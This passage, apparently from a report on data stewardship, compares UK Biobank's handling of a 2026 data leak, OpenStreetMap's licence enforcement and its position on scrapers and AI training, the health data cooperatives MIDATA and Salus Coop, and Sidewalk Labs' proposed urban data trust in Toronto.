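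Alibaba could remove the listings quickly because it controlled the marketplace. It had no contract with UK Biobank, so the charity relied on diplomacy and the company's goodwill. Removing a listing also does not delete the data, since Xianyu hosts only the offer and some sellers mentioned delivering through a separate online storage service. Murray reported that Alibaba did not believe anyone had bought the data, and the Oversight Committee repeated this, but neither could rule out that copies had changed hands elsewhere.

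The measure that prevented the most harm may have been UK Biobank's 2025 agreement to keep the coded records of its volunteers' family doctors off the platform until there was an output check. UK Biobank had wanted these records for a long time. According to Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026), the government approved access in February 2026, made NHS England legally responsible for the data, and expected the records to double the number of known cases of conditions such as arthritis and dementia. The records were still not on the platform when the sellers' advertisements appeared two months later, so they could not be stolen from it.

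NHS England could enforce that condition because it had not yet handed over the data. UK Biobank badly wanted the data, so it had a reason to build the check. The institutions that promised to delete their downloads had already received what they wanted by the time they had to delete them. UK Biobank has since extended the condition to all newly linked health data.

The bans were a weaker tool. They matter to a hospital that wants to use UK Biobank again, and Murray mentioned that UK Biobank had previously suspended Yale University's access over a data breach. But UK Biobank can't revoke the registration of a postgraduate who never registered. The Second Xiangya Hospital's project had also downloaded data in earlier years. UK Biobank ordered it to delete them and received a confirmation, but that kind of assurance had already proved hard to check.

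Other authorities have been slower. Criminal investigators at the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, are looking into whether a third party broke the law. The Health Research Authority, which runs research ethics reviews, announced in *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* (2026) that it was investigating whether there had been a serious breach of UK Biobank's ethics approval.

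### Reopening with an output check

The Oversight Committee recommended that nobody be able to take individual records off the platform again. It also wanted UK Biobank to set up its own security team, hire outside experts to test its systems and get rid of as many old downloads as possible. UK Biobank accepted all nine recommendations.

UK Biobank then had to decide how much research to allow before the automated check was ready. In April it had hoped to reopen in early May. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, describes the phased return planned for September. At first, researchers could analyse data but not take results away. Later in 2026, staff would check a limited number of files by hand, and by early 2027 an automated system would let researchers take out all their results. Under the Oversight Committee's more detailed timetable, the automated checker would be finished between April and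 June 2027.

UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* set three conditions for each researcher to return. Outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, the public bodies that supply health data had to approve, and the researcher's institution had to be up to date with its training, reports and deletions.

The platform stayed closed through September, and in the middle of the month researchers were still asking for a reopening date. On 22 October, Collins announced that an independent cybersecurity company had confirmed that the platform met security requirements, according to *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), an article by the Chinese business news outlet Caixin. UK Biobank was then waiting for approval from the government and the health-data bodies. *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a late-November notice from the University of Manchester, invites researchers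 to a session on 16 December at which a UK Biobank training officer will explain the staged reopening. The reopening was therefore still in preparation in early December, more than seven months after the closure. UK Biobank expects to add new data next in the first half of 2027, according to its *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026).

UK Biobank's tender, *"Airlock" Output Checking System OCS Decision Engine Development Partner* (2026), describes two parts of the planned automated check. The first will examine each file for sensitive information and rate it red, amber or green. Red files will fail and green files will pass. The second will give each researcher a confidence score based on their past behaviour, and that score will determine how staff review the amber files.

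The Oversight Committee thought that with such a check in place, manual or automatic, an incident like the one in April "should no longer be possible". That seems right for whole tables of volunteers' records, if the check works as planned, because a file with a row for each of 500,000 people looks very different from a graph or a table of averages. Smaller thefts would be harder to catch, and no output check can stop someone photographing a screen. In at least two of the April cases, according to the hospitals, someone used a trusted colleague's account, and a thief who did that again would have the colleague's good confidence score.

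The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), published on 2 July 2026, sets out how organisations like UK Biobank that hold human genetic data and receive government funding should decide who gets access, how those people should use the data, and what to consider when an applicant is abroad. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) lists its main requirements as secure data environments, controls on international access and protective measures based on the Five Safes. Because this is guidance and not a new law, its force comes mostly from funding and access to public health records, both of which UK Biobank needs. UK Biobank expects NHS England to assess its platform for accreditation as a secure data environment by the end of 2027, and plans to replace the platform in 2028.

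None of this recovers the files that institutions downloaded before 2024. UK Biobank is now using its custody of the data to enforce its old contracts, by readmitting only institutions that have confirmed their deletions. This gives a university that needs the platform a strong reason to search its servers, but gives no such reason to a group that has finished with UK Biobank and kept a copy. UK Biobank is also asking senior people at each institution to step in where a project's lead has not complied. The last projects with downloads under the old rules must end, and delete their data, by April 2027.

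## Control by licence: OpenStreetMap

Anyone can download the whole OpenStreetMap map without registering or giving a reason, so there have always been complete copies of its data on computers it cannot reach. UK Biobank is trying to get out of the same position. The OpenStreetMap Foundation therefore relies on its licence. Unlike UK Biobank's access agreement, which researchers' institutions sign, the licence does not need a signature, but a user who breaks its conditions loses permission to use the data.

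That threat works only where the law forbids using the data without permission. A street map consists mostly of facts, such as the name of a road or the position of a water tap, and countries differ on whether anyone can have rights over a collection of facts.

### What the foundation can and cannot do

Volunteers build OpenStreetMap by surveying streets, tracing aerial photographs and importing open datasets. According to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Licence/Licence and Legal FAQ*, contributors keep the copyright in what they add, while the foundation holds the rights in the database as a whole. Contributors let the foundation publish their work only under a specific open licence, so it cannot sell a company an exemption. Changing the licence would require a vote of all active contributors.

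The foundation also cannot choose who uses its data, whereas UK Biobank can turn applicants away at the start. In December 2025, an Indian mapper complained about proxyearth.org, a website that exposed data on millions of Indian mobile phone users and plotted their locations on OpenStreetMap. The site had not broken the licence, which permits every kind of use, and it gave OpenStreetMap full credit. But it loaded its map images from the foundation's own servers, and the foundation could block that access. According to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Licensing Working Group/Minutes/2025-12-08* (2025), the volunteers who handle legal matters passed that decision to the board.

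Open Data Commons' *Open Database License (ODbL) v1.0* sets the conditions. Anyone who publishes a map or other finished product made from the data (a "produced work") must tell its viewers where the data came from and that the data are available under the licence. Anyone who publishes an altered or extended version of the database (a "derivative database") must release it on the same terms. This second condition, share-alike, stops a company from improving the volunteers' work and selling the result as a closed product. Neither condition applies to use inside a single organisation.

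A breach ends the user's permission automatically. However, a first-time offender who fixes the problem within 30 days of a notice from the foundation gets the permission back permanently. A company can therefore leave out the credit for years, add it when the foundation complains and carry on using the map.

### A company merges its address list with the map

Suppose a parcel company runs a list of 60,000 customer addresses across France through a search tool built on OpenStreetMap and saves the coordinates. Under the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Licence/Community Guidelines/Geocoding* (2017), the company can publish the list without sharing it under the licence, because each result is a tiny extract. The search tool must credit OpenStreetMap. If the company instead used the tool to collect nearly all the addresses in a city, it could publish them only under the licence, because it would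 be rebuilding part of the map.

Next, the company links its own delivery notes to addresses in OpenStreetMap. It doesn't have to share the notes, because it wrote all of them and the map contains no delivery notes.

The company then combines its own French addresses with OpenStreetMap's and deletes the duplicates to get the fullest possible list. The result is very probably a derivative database, and the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Licence/Community Guidelines/Collective Database Guideline* (2016) uses a merged list of restaurants as its example. The company can still keep the list private if only its own staff use it. If it sells the list, it must let the buyer have all the addresses under OpenStreetMap's licence, including the ones it collected itself, and the buyer may then give them away.

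The company would also have to share the merged address list if it published only a map drawn from it. It could put any terms it liked on the map, but it would have to offer recipients either the merged addresses or a file of its changes.

The company cannot avoid this by putting its extra addresses in a separate layer. Under the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Licence/Community Guidelines/Horizontal Map Layers* (2014), a layer of "all cemeteries not found in the OpenStreetMap data layers" must be shared, because someone had to compare the two sources to make it. But the company could use OpenStreetMap's addresses for France and its own for Belgium without sharing the Belgian ones.

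In practice, it can be unclear whether the sharing duty applies. In February 2026, a Dutch map maker asked whether it covered a map that used data from the sports app Strava to estimate which paths were open to the public. The working group answered in March that it did not, because OpenStreetMap has no equivalent of such an estimate. This reading was generous to the map maker, since OpenStreetMap does record whether some paths are public.

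The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Licence/Community Guidelines* give only the foundation's interpretation of the licence. A court would make the final decision, though the foundation hopes judges would take its views into account.

### Copyright, database right and contract

The licence relies on three kinds of legal right, whose strength varies by country. Under its terms, the governing law is that of the place where someone tries to enforce it.

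In the European Union, the database right is the strongest of the three. A 1996 directive gives it to whoever invests substantially in collecting, checking or presenting the contents of a database. The holder can stop others from copying or republishing a substantial part, even if the contents are plain facts. The foundation would not have to prove that the copier had agreed to the licence.

Britain kept its own version of this right when it left the EU, so the foundation, which is registered in Britain, can use it there. But British organisations do not get the EU right in databases made since the start of 2021. The foundation's older EU rights continue, though it is unclear how far they cover a map that volunteers change every day. Moving to an EU country could remove the doubt for new data. According to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Licensing Working Group/Minutes/2026-01-12* (2026),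 the board had considered meeting a law firm about a move but found the first meeting too expensive and was looking for a cheaper firm.

The United States has no database right. In 1991, its Supreme Court ruled that a telephone company had no copyright in the names and numbers in its directory, however much work it had put into compiling them. Copyright can protect the way someone selects and arranges facts, but an American company could probably copy a list of coordinates without infringing copyright.

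That leaves contract, which binds only people who have agreed to it. Under the licence, whenever a copy passes from one user to another, the foundation offers its terms directly to the new recipient. But an offer still has to be accepted, and a company in Ohio that bought coordinates from a supplier and never saw the licence would have a good argument that it had not agreed to anything.

### The 2012 change of licence

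Until 2012, the foundation published the map under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA, which also required credit and sharing but relied on copyright alone. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *License Proposal* (2009) argued for replacing it, partly on the grounds that copyright protects data poorly in the United States. The old licence also did not distinguish between the data and a map made from them. A company that improved the data to make a map did not have to release the improvements, which the volunteers wanted most.

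By then, Creative Commons was in effect recommending that people put data in the public domain with no conditions. According to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *License Proposal*, a substantial part of the community wanted to keep share-alike. OpenStreetMap therefore chose a new licence that kept control over the data, although giving up control would have been simpler.

The foundation had to ask every contributor to agree to the change, because they owned the copyright in their work and had licensed it only on the old terms. In July 2012, it ran software that went through the map's history and removed the contributions of people who had refused or never replied, along with later edits that depended on those contributions. That left gaps for other mappers to fill. The new licence took effect in September. The old data, including the removed parts, are still available from the archives under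 the old licence.

The foundation lost data when it changed the licence, but the contributor terms now make another change easier. The active contributors could vote to move everyone's data to a different open licence, and according to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Licence/Licence Compatibility*, the new one might not include share-alike. A mapper who opposed the change could no longer withhold their contributions.

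### How the foundation handles missing credit

The foundation relies on mappers to notice breaches. In 2025, a French contributor reported that Dopper, a Dutch maker of water bottles, seemed to have copied more than 130,000 water taps from OpenStreetMap into Google Maps for a marketing campaign. Every tap the contributor checked had the same coordinates on both maps, even where the tap no longer existed. An independent survey would be very unlikely to reproduce such mistakes. The contributor later supplied about 98 locations that matched exactly or to within a metre.

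The working group wrote to Dopper in June 2025 and got no answer, so it took the evidence to a lawyer at Google. By March 2026, Google seemed to have removed Dopper as a source, but Dopper's website still showed the taps on an OpenStreetMap background with no credit. The group wanted Dopper to release the data on any taps it had added from other sources, as share-alike would require.

The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Licensing Working Group/Minutes/2026-02-09* (2026) records the group's decision to ask the board for authority to act against Dopper through a Dutch lawyer. A month later, the group saw no point in going further unless the foundation was willing to take legal action. By May, it had tried several more email addresses and could report only that its message to the chief executive had not bounced. Dopper was a better target than most, because EU law is about as favourable to the foundation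 as any.

Google could act because it controlled its own map, just as Alibaba controlled the marketplace where UK Biobank's data appeared. The group looks for similar intermediaries in other cases. When Italian mappers found about 40 uncredited map images for sale on Adobe Stock, a picture library, the group decided to send Adobe a takedown notice under American copyright law. According to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Licensing Working Group/Minutes/2026-05-11* (2026), the group expected Adobe to remove the images without checking whether the claim was valid. The images could return if the seller objected, and the foundation would then have to negotiate or sue.

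The chief executive of LinkMyRide, a transport app, promised in May 2025 to credit OpenStreetMap, then stopped replying. Irish mappers wanted to threaten to have the app removed from the app stores, but the group preferred to go through Mapbox, which supplied the app's map. Tom Lee, a member of the group, works for Mapbox. His job there helped in this case, but it could also give the company a way to capture the group.

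Many cases drag on. In 2022, someone complained about the map used by the parcel company Evri, formerly Hermes. Evri admitted in March 2026 that the OpenStreetMap credit was missing, but did not answer the next email. The group planned to write again from an official foundation address to give the message more weight. The Evri case was one of eight complaints from 2021 and 2022 that were still on the agenda in May 2026.

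The group has few members and meets for about an hour a month. For 2026, the board suggested a budget of €3,000, mainly for protecting the foundation's trademarks. The group has to decide which breaches are worth pursuing. When someone complained that the app of Grab, a large ride-hailing company in Southeast Asia, credited "GrabMaps" instead of OpenStreetMap, the group considered whether it would have to say that it was ill-equipped to handle this "troublesome edge case". Some companies, including Mapbox, put the credit behind an information button, which many mappers dislike. The group asked the complainant what Grab's button showed and had received no reply a month later. Grab is a corporate member of the foundation.

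The foundation had not gone to court in any of these cases by May 2026. Most of them concern credit, which anyone can check by looking at a map. A breach of share-alike is much harder to detect, since the parcel company could draw its map from a merged address list and claim that all the addresses were its own.

### Scrapers

Since early 2026, the foundation's main complaint about AI has been the load on its servers. In heise online's *OpenStreetMap is concerned*, Grant Slater, the engineer responsible for the servers, said that abusive traffic used to come from one or a few internet addresses, each making more than 10,000 requests, but that 100,000 addresses had now made a few requests each in a single week. The requests were for data that the foundation already gives away as weekly downloads.

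It is less certain who was behind this. The foundation's engineers blame AI scrapers, and many requests seem to come from software that amateurs wrote with AI tools. The traffic arrives through residential proxies, which route requests through households' internet connections, so the engineers can't easily tell who ordered it. The published accounts do not name an AI developer.

According to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Operations/Minutes/2026-03-05* (2026), Slater had blocked more than 100,000 IP addresses, but the scrapers kept changing them. The foundation also wrote to two proxy companies, IPRoyal and Bright Data, and asked Bright Data to block all its customers from OpenStreetMap. IPRoyal would not stop and asked for more information, but the engineers did not want to reveal how they detect the traffic because the scrapers could use that information to avoid detection. The OpenStreetMap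 Foundation's *Licensing Working Group/Minutes/2026-03-09* (2026) list a lawsuit among the options, followed by "No money for an attorney." Bright Data had already won court cases over scraping Facebook and Twitter.

The working group suspected that the scrapers avoided the free downloads because the licence is clearly stated there. Avoiding the licence notice would matter most in the United States, where a company could argue that it had never seen the terms. The engineers therefore discussed putting a licence link on every page. The licence doesn't apply to copying just one item, such as a shop, but under its definition, systematically collecting small pieces may amount to taking a substantial part of the database. A scraper who copied the whole map page by page would then have to meet the same credit and sharing requirements as someone who downloaded it.

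### Models trained on the map

The working group first took a position on machine learning in 2019. According to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Licensing Working Group/Minutes/2019-04-11* (2019), the group regarded a training set made from the map as a derivative database and the trained model as a produced work. It would claim no rights in the model's output unless that output was in effect a copy of the map.

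The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *OpenStreetMap Attribution Guideline* (2021), which was still on its website in June 2026, applies the licence to a developer who takes building outlines from OpenStreetMap, matches them with satellite pictures and trains a model to spot buildings in new pictures. The developer must share the training set if it is publicly used, and must credit OpenStreetMap in the model's documentation. The licence does not cover the buildings the model finds, unless the model has memorised its training data so thoroughly that someone can use it to recreate a substantial part of the map.

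The guideline does not address a chatbot trained on map data along with billions of web pages. By the working group's reasoning, its developer would have to credit OpenStreetMap but would not have to release the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The licence might still apply to the training data, because publishing a produced work counts as public use of the derivative database behind it. If a model is a produced work, its developer would have to offer users the map-based part of the training set, or the method for making it. The web pages would probably count as a separate collection that the developer could keep private.

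The foundation would struggle to enforce this, since developers rarely publish their training data and a model's answers seldom show which data they draw on. Developers may not even need the licence, because it does not override legal exceptions. A 2019 EU directive lets anyone with lawful access to a database copy it for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved that right, and it is unclear whether publishing data under a licence with conditions counts as a reservation. In the United States, a developer could argue that the facts have no copyright or that training is fair use. If either argument succeeded, the foundation could rely only on contract to enforce its terms, even the requirement to give credit.

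## Control by members: health data cooperatives

Unlike UK Biobank and OpenStreetMap, health data cooperatives generally ask the people who supplied their data before each new use. They also let members elect and remove the board. Two of the best known are MIDATA in Switzerland and Salus Coop in Barcelona. Formally, both give people far more control than UK Biobank does, but they are much smaller.

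### What it means to own a cooperative

The members of a cooperative can dismiss its board simply because they disagree with it, which most charity donors and trust beneficiaries cannot do. Members usually have one vote each, whereas a company's shareholders have votes in proportion to their shares.

In court, though, a member may be worse off than a trust's beneficiary. According to Fink (2024), a cooperative's managers have fiduciary duties, but their first loyalty is to the cooperative. If a decision helped the cooperative and hurt one member, that member would probably have to persuade the others to reverse it.

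Members can also own and run a cooperative without being able to sell it or take money out. The statutes that MIDATA (2019) adopted in June of that year require each member to buy one share for 40 Swiss francs. The share pays no interest, and members get nothing back when they leave. Swiss law lets a cooperative distribute profits if its statutes provide for it, according to kmu.admin.ch's government guide *Cooperative company*, but MIDATA's statutes rule this out. If MIDATA closed, any money left would go to another non-profit with similar aims.

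### MIDATA's accounts

MIDATA is a non-profit cooperative under Swiss law, and its founders modelled it on a bank. A person opens an account, deposits copies of their data and decides who may use them. *Ethical sharing of health data in online platforms* describes how MIDATA encrypts each person's data separately, so that even its managers cannot open an account without the holder's permission. Ernst Hafen, a co-founder, reported in 2016 that three outside companies, including two teams of ethical hackers, had tested the platform's security.

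Having a MIDATA account does not make someone a member of the cooperative. MIDATA's *Frequently asked questions* explains that people open a free account by joining a project, and have the same rights over their data whether or not they join the cooperative. People can also become members without an account. The people who vote are therefore not necessarily the people whose data MIDATA holds, although its statutes commit it to encouraging account holders to join.

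Nobody, including MIDATA, may use account holders' data without their express and informed consent. The rule also applies to anonymised data, which data protection law generally does not cover.

### How a research request gets through

Suppose a team at a Swiss hospital wants to know how soon hay fever gets worse after the pollen count rises. The team sends MIDATA a proposal for an app that will store its users' answers in MIDATA accounts. Ally Science, a real MIDATA project, collected allergy symptoms and locations through a phone app for a similar purpose. MIDATA's *Projects* says that every project must meet legal, ethical and technical standards and should bring a real benefit to participants and society.

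The cooperative's data ethics council then reviews the proposal. The general assembly elects the council's three to seven members, none of whom may sit on the board. The council tries to reach a unanimous view, votes if it can't, and has to give its reasons. It might recommend that the app record a user's postcode instead of their exact position.

The council only advises. The board decides what to do with its recommendation and sets the terms on which the hospital pays the cooperative. Short descriptions of MIDATA can leave this out. For example, a February 2026 New York Times article, quoted in MIDATA's *My Data*, mentions that an elected ethics board reviews requests, but not that another body makes the final decision. The board would still take a risk by ignoring the council, which can call an extraordinary general assembly where members could dismiss the board.

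If the board approves, the hospital releases its app. A woman in Bern installs it, opens a MIDATA account during setup and reads the study's data request. She can share her symptom diary and withhold everything else in her account. MIDATA logs each access to her data. The hospital receives data only from people who agreed.

The following spring she changes her mind. She can immediately stop the transfer, export her data, delete it from the platform or close her account. If she had also joined the cooperative, she would have to give notice by the end of September to leave at the end of the year, and she could keep her account. But the statutes give her power only over data on MIDATA's platform, so she cannot use them to recover what the hospital has already received. Swiss research rules also generally let a study finish analysing data it collected before a participant withdrew.

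### Consent binds the researcher, and the vote binds the board

The hospital cannot see the woman's data until she consents, even if the whole assembly supports the hay fever study. The members' vote affects the hospital only indirectly, through the board and council they elect. The woman also cannot release her data through MIDATA to a project that the board has turned down.

If the imaginary town's cooperative decided everything by majority, a resident who was outvoted on the £300,000 diabetes deal would still have their records sent to the drug company. MIDATA protects that resident but has less bargaining power as a result. It cannot promise a company a complete set of records, and its members cannot hold out together for better terms, because any of them may agree to a study on their own.

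MIDATA's control is strongest before data leave its platform. After that, it has no more control over the hospital's copy than UK Biobank has over copies already downloaded.

Members' control over the board also depends on how many take part. The statutes set no minimum attendance for the general assembly, and most decisions need only a majority of the votes cast. If MIDATA had 1,000 members and 30 attended, 16 could replace the board.

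The current board looks more like a group of founders and experts than of patients. MIDATA's *Organization* lists five directors. The president is a professor in Bern who also belongs to the management that the board is supposed to supervise, and another director designed the computer platform. The ethics council has a law professor, a specialist in digital participation and a patient advocate. Experts are useful on such bodies, and members may well be happy with these people, but the members' vote is a check only if they would use it.

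### Salus Coop

Salus, a cooperative founded in 2017, grew out of *Towards citizen governance and management of health data* (2016), a study by the Barcelona consultancy Ideas for Change. The researchers interviewed more than 35 people, including doctors, lawyers and people from patients' associations, and discussed four ways of governing health data with 34 participants. The participants wanted to know who would use their data and why, and did not want individual payments or a central store of records.

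Salus Coop's *Citizen data cooperative for health research* describes its survey, Triem ("we choose" in Catalan), in which about 600 people judged more than 8,000 invented requests for health data. The requests varied in who was asking, what they wanted, why, and how they would share the results. Respondents agreed to donate 87% of the time when a public body or university was studying chronic or rare diseases and would publish openly. The figure fell to 72% if a private organisation was asking and to 64% if the results would stay closed. For most other combinations it was 38%. Offers of money or other rewards made no difference. Respondents did not have to hand over any data, so real donation rates would probably be lower.

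Salus turned the results into a standard licence. It allows only non-commercial research into chronic and rare diseases. Researchers must share their results for free and protect donors' privacy, and donors can change their preferences at any time. In effect, Salus sets the same rules for everyone, and each person accepts or refuses particular studies. A researcher in the EU who relies on a donor's consent and goes beyond it also breaks data protection law, so the licence does not depend on contract alone.

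To join a study, a donor registers in the Salus app, proves their identity and lets the app copy data from other health apps on their phone. Salus stores the data with codes in place of names. The donor then chooses a research campaign from a list, accepts its consent form and gives it access to the data. Salus records the acceptance on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, so it can later prove what the donor agreed to.

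Salus's outline of this process goes straight from the campaign to the donor's consent, without a review by members or an elected council. The researchers' own ethics committee would normally have examined the study. Vall d'Hebron, a Barcelona hospital that agreed to work with Salus on COVID-19 research, confirms that donors may withdraw at any time. But the app stores some of the data on a network that can copy files to many computers, so it may be hard to be sure that all of a donor's data has been deleted.

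### How small they are

By July 2018, 8,100 people had registered for the allergy app Ally Science. They were account holders, and probably only a minority paid to become members. MIDATA's website gives no current totals for members, completed studies or income, but members can inspect the financial accounts before each annual assembly.

MIDATA is still running. Its entry in the business directory Online Info .ch, *MIDATA Genossenschaft*, listed it as active in June 2026. In March 2026, MIDATA announced an award for SERO, a suicide-prevention app. The cooperative also quotes a 2026 comparison of health data intermediaries by Jan Oleszczuk-Zygmuntowski, who thought MIDATA's model "empowers the people involved the most".

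Salus had 46 members in 2017, 15 of them "collaborating" members. It still had managers when Tempini and Doughty interviewed them for *Still unproven* (2024), but it is unclear how active it is now or how many studies have used its donors' data.

Tempini and Doughty looked for independent research on how health data cooperatives work in practice and found none, more than ten years after the first cooperatives appeared. In interviews with managers, they found problems that the cooperatives had put off because others seemed more urgent. They concluded that the cooperatives were "still largely an unproven model". That is a fair summary of the evidence, since most descriptions of MIDATA and Salus come from people who helped to create them.

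The other organisation they studied, the Liverpool Civic Data Cooperative, is not a cooperative in the usual sense. A regional public authority funds it, according to the organisation's *CDC Economic Evaluation Report* (2026). The report projects benefits worth 1.95 times the costs, but only if the region adopts the scheme at scale.

Outside health care, The Good Data, a British cooperative, tried to support itself by selling its members' browsing data on terms it considered ethical. It collected the data through a browser add-on. The cooperative had dissolved by 2021. The reasons for its closure are poorly documented, but its position was weak from the start. One person's browsing history is worth very little, so it needed many members, and its customers could buy similar data from brokers who had not asked people's permission.

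### Why they have stayed small

Money partly explains why these cooperatives stay small. MIDATA's accounts are free, and 1,000 new members would bring in a one-time 40,000 francs, less than half a year's pay for a Swiss software developer. The rest has to come from projects and funders. Salus gave up another source of income when it excluded commercial research, although its own survey suggests that most people would have accepted some private studies. But UK Biobank also relies on outside funders, so a lack of revenue of its own keeps a steward small only when nobody else is willing to pay.

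A second obstacle is that hospitals keep the records, and a cooperative holds only the copies its members manage to obtain. The GDPR's right to portability is of limited help because it covers data a person provided, such as answers to a questionnaire, but not a doctor's diagnosis. It also applies only where the organisation relies on consent or a contract, and hospitals often rely on other legal grounds. Patients can ask for a copy under the right of access, but it may arrive in a format that is hard to upload.

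MIDATA avoids this problem by collecting new data through apps. MIDATA's *Cooperative* describes a focus on health data and smartphone services. The drawback of this approach is that MIDATA grows one study at a time. People join because they have hay fever or multiple sclerosis and a researcher has built an app for it, and they have little reason to add data once the study ends. This seems to me the most likely limit on the number of accounts.

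Low turnout cannot explain why few people open accounts, because opening one doesn't require voting. It does weaken members' control over the board. Membership is hard to sell because an account holder who pays 40 francs gets one vote and no additional rights over their data, while everyone else benefits from good governance for free. The Swiss don't object to cooperatives in general, since more than two million of them belong to the supermarket cooperative Migros.

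MIDATA argues against paying people for their data because payment would attract participants who do not have the disease being studied, or tempt people to report too often or inaccurately. A survey by Salus suggests that payment would not bring in many more donors. Salus has also tried to make donating easy. *Do you know SalusCoop mobile app*, published by Punt TIC, a Catalan network of public computer centres, promotes donating as something people can do "from the couch". MIDATA's founders expected it to grow through sister cooperatives abroad that would share its platform, and in 2018 they were working with institutions in Berlin, Rotterdam, Belgium and Oxford. MIDATA's website still describes research access through such national cooperatives as something for the future.

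### The right to move health records

EU law has begun to recognise data cooperatives. *The Data Governance Act and the EU's move towards facilitating data sharing*, written while the act was still a proposal, welcomed its recognition that cooperatives can help people "negotiate terms and conditions for data processing before they consent". The final act, passed in 2022, requires cooperatives that act as data intermediaries to be neutral, so they cannot exploit the data themselves. This protects members but removes another possible source of income. The Living Library's *Neutrality and competitiveness of data intermediaries under the DGA* summarises research into how the act would have to change for neutral intermediaries to cover their costs.

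The European Health Data Space regulation could matter more, because it will give patients free electronic access to their records in a common format. It entered into force in March 2025 and mostly applies from 2029. A Salus donor could then download a hospital file and add it to the data from their phone, which would remove much of the second obstacle.

The same regulation also lets researchers bypass the cooperatives. Hospitals will have to make records available through public bodies for approved research without asking each patient, although patients can opt out. Santamaria Echeverria (2025), in *Collective Governance of Health Data*, places the regulation at the "no consent" end of EU health data law. A researcher who can apply to one office for millions of records has little reason to recruit donors through Salus, so the regulation may well hurt cooperatives more than it helps them.

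Companies will be able to apply too. Seventeen scholars have warned that corporations could profit from the public's health data without sharing the benefits fairly, according to an article on The Living Library. Salus's licence would prevent this for its donors' own copies, but would not bind a company that obtained the same people's records from a hospital. A cooperative could urge its members to opt out together until companies offered better terms, but it would need far more members than Salus had in 2017 for companies to notice.

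MIDATA's account holders mostly live in Switzerland, where the regulation does not apply. Both cooperatives are probably safest collecting data that no hospital has, such as a daily record of someone's hay fever symptoms.

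## A trust designed by the company it would oversee: Sidewalk Labs in Toronto

MIDATA can ask a member whether a hospital may use her data, but nobody can ask everyone who walks past a traffic camera. For the district it planned on Toronto's waterfront, Sidewalk Labs instead proposed an Urban Data Trust that would decide for the public who could collect data there and on what terms. Sidewalk would have had to apply to the trust like any other company, but it had also designed the trust.

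### From the bid to the withdrawal

Waterfront Toronto is a development agency that the Canadian, Ontario and Toronto governments set up in 2001 to rebuild disused port land. It has its own board, and freedom of information law does not cover it. In March 2017 it invited bids for Quayside, a 12-acre site. Sidewalk offered to commit US$50 million and won, and the two signed a first agreement that October.

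The way the agency chose its partner caused distrust from the start. *How the Law Makes Smart Cities Unaccountable* (Botero Arcila, 2025) reports that Ontario's auditor general found Sidewalk and the agency had been in frequent contact before the agency called for bids. Neither the agency's board nor the mayor's office had much time to review the deal. The agency replied that it had shared information with other bidders too.

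Sidewalk at first promised to protect privacy but gave few other details about its plans for the data. In October 2018 it proposed that an independent "civic data trust" control the data from the district's physical spaces. Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner who was advising the company, resigned the same month. She wanted every sensor to strip out identifying details as it collected the data. Sidewalk promised this for its own sensors but could not promise it for other companies, and later said the trust would decide.

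Opponents launched the #BlockSidewalk campaign in February 2019. In April the Canadian Civil Liberties Association sued the agency and all three governments. Sidewalk published its 1,500-page master plan on 24 June, with a renamed and more detailed Urban Data Trust. According to Sidewalk Labs' *Digital Innovation Appendix*, the agency's chairman, Stephen Diamond, issued an open letter the same day listing "threshold issues" that the two sides had to resolve, including digital governance.

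Waterfront Toronto's panel of digital advisers responded in September with its *DSAP Preliminary Commentary* (2019). The panel recommended that the agency and its government partners take over the design of data governance, and that Sidewalk explain its own data collection more clearly. It did not present these recommendations as a consensus. Later that month, Ontario's privacy commissioner, Brian Beamish, sent Diamond a detailed critique of the trust.

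On 31 October the agency let the project continue on several conditions. Sidewalk agreed to give up the trust and the term "urban data", follow existing privacy law, store personal information in Canada, and limit its plans to Quayside. It then wrote a more cautious digital plan that gave the agency a central role. On 7 May 2020 it withdrew from the project.

### What the trust would have controlled

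Sidewalk Labs' *Digital Innovation*, a chapter of the master plan, defines urban data mainly by where the data are collected. The term covers data from streets, parks and squares, and from private places that the public uses, such as shops and lobbies. It also covers data that a third party collects in someone's private space, such as a landlord's readings of a tenant's energy use. The data do not have to identify anyone, so the trust would have reviewed even a count of pedestrians, which Canadian privacy law does not cover.

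The trust would not have overseen what Sidewalk called transaction data, meaning information that people hand over through an app, a website or a paper form. A ride-hailing company would have needed the trust's approval for cameras on its cars, but not for the trip and payment records in its app.

The trust would have been a non-profit with a five-member board. Sidewalk suggested filling the seats with an expert in data governance, privacy or intellectual property, and one member each from the community, the public sector, academia and Canadian business. The board would have hired a chief data officer to draft the charter and the rules, run the trust and decide on applications. Sidewalk compared the board to the ethics boards that review university research and to social media companies' in-house content moderation boards. The second comparison is odd because the trust was supposed to be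 independent.

The proposed trust was not meant to be a legal trust, and nobody would have owed residents a trustee's duties. Sidewalk explained that legal trusts "are not designed to benefit the general public". That is wrong as a general statement, because charitable trusts are designed to do so, but some lawyers doubted that a data trust would fit Canadian charity law.

### A parking garage applies for cameras

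One of Sidewalk's examples was a parking garage whose operator wants to install security cameras. The operator would first classify the data. Card payments are transaction data, but the cameras record a place the public uses, so their footage is urban data and the operator must apply.

The application would include a Responsible Data Use Assessment, a longer version of the privacy assessments that Canadian governments already use. The operator would have to explain the cameras' purpose, why less intrusive methods would not be enough, where the footage would be stored, whether anyone would sell it and how it might affect particular groups. The chief data officer would then weigh the benefits against the risks. The operator could sell personal information or use it for advertising only with the explicit consent of the people concerned, and its application would face closer scrutiny.

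If the officer approved, the operator would register the cameras, accept audits and sign a contract with the trust. By default, the operator would also have to make the data public once it no longer identified anyone. A fee under each contract would cover the trust's costs, including the salaries of the chief data officer and staff.

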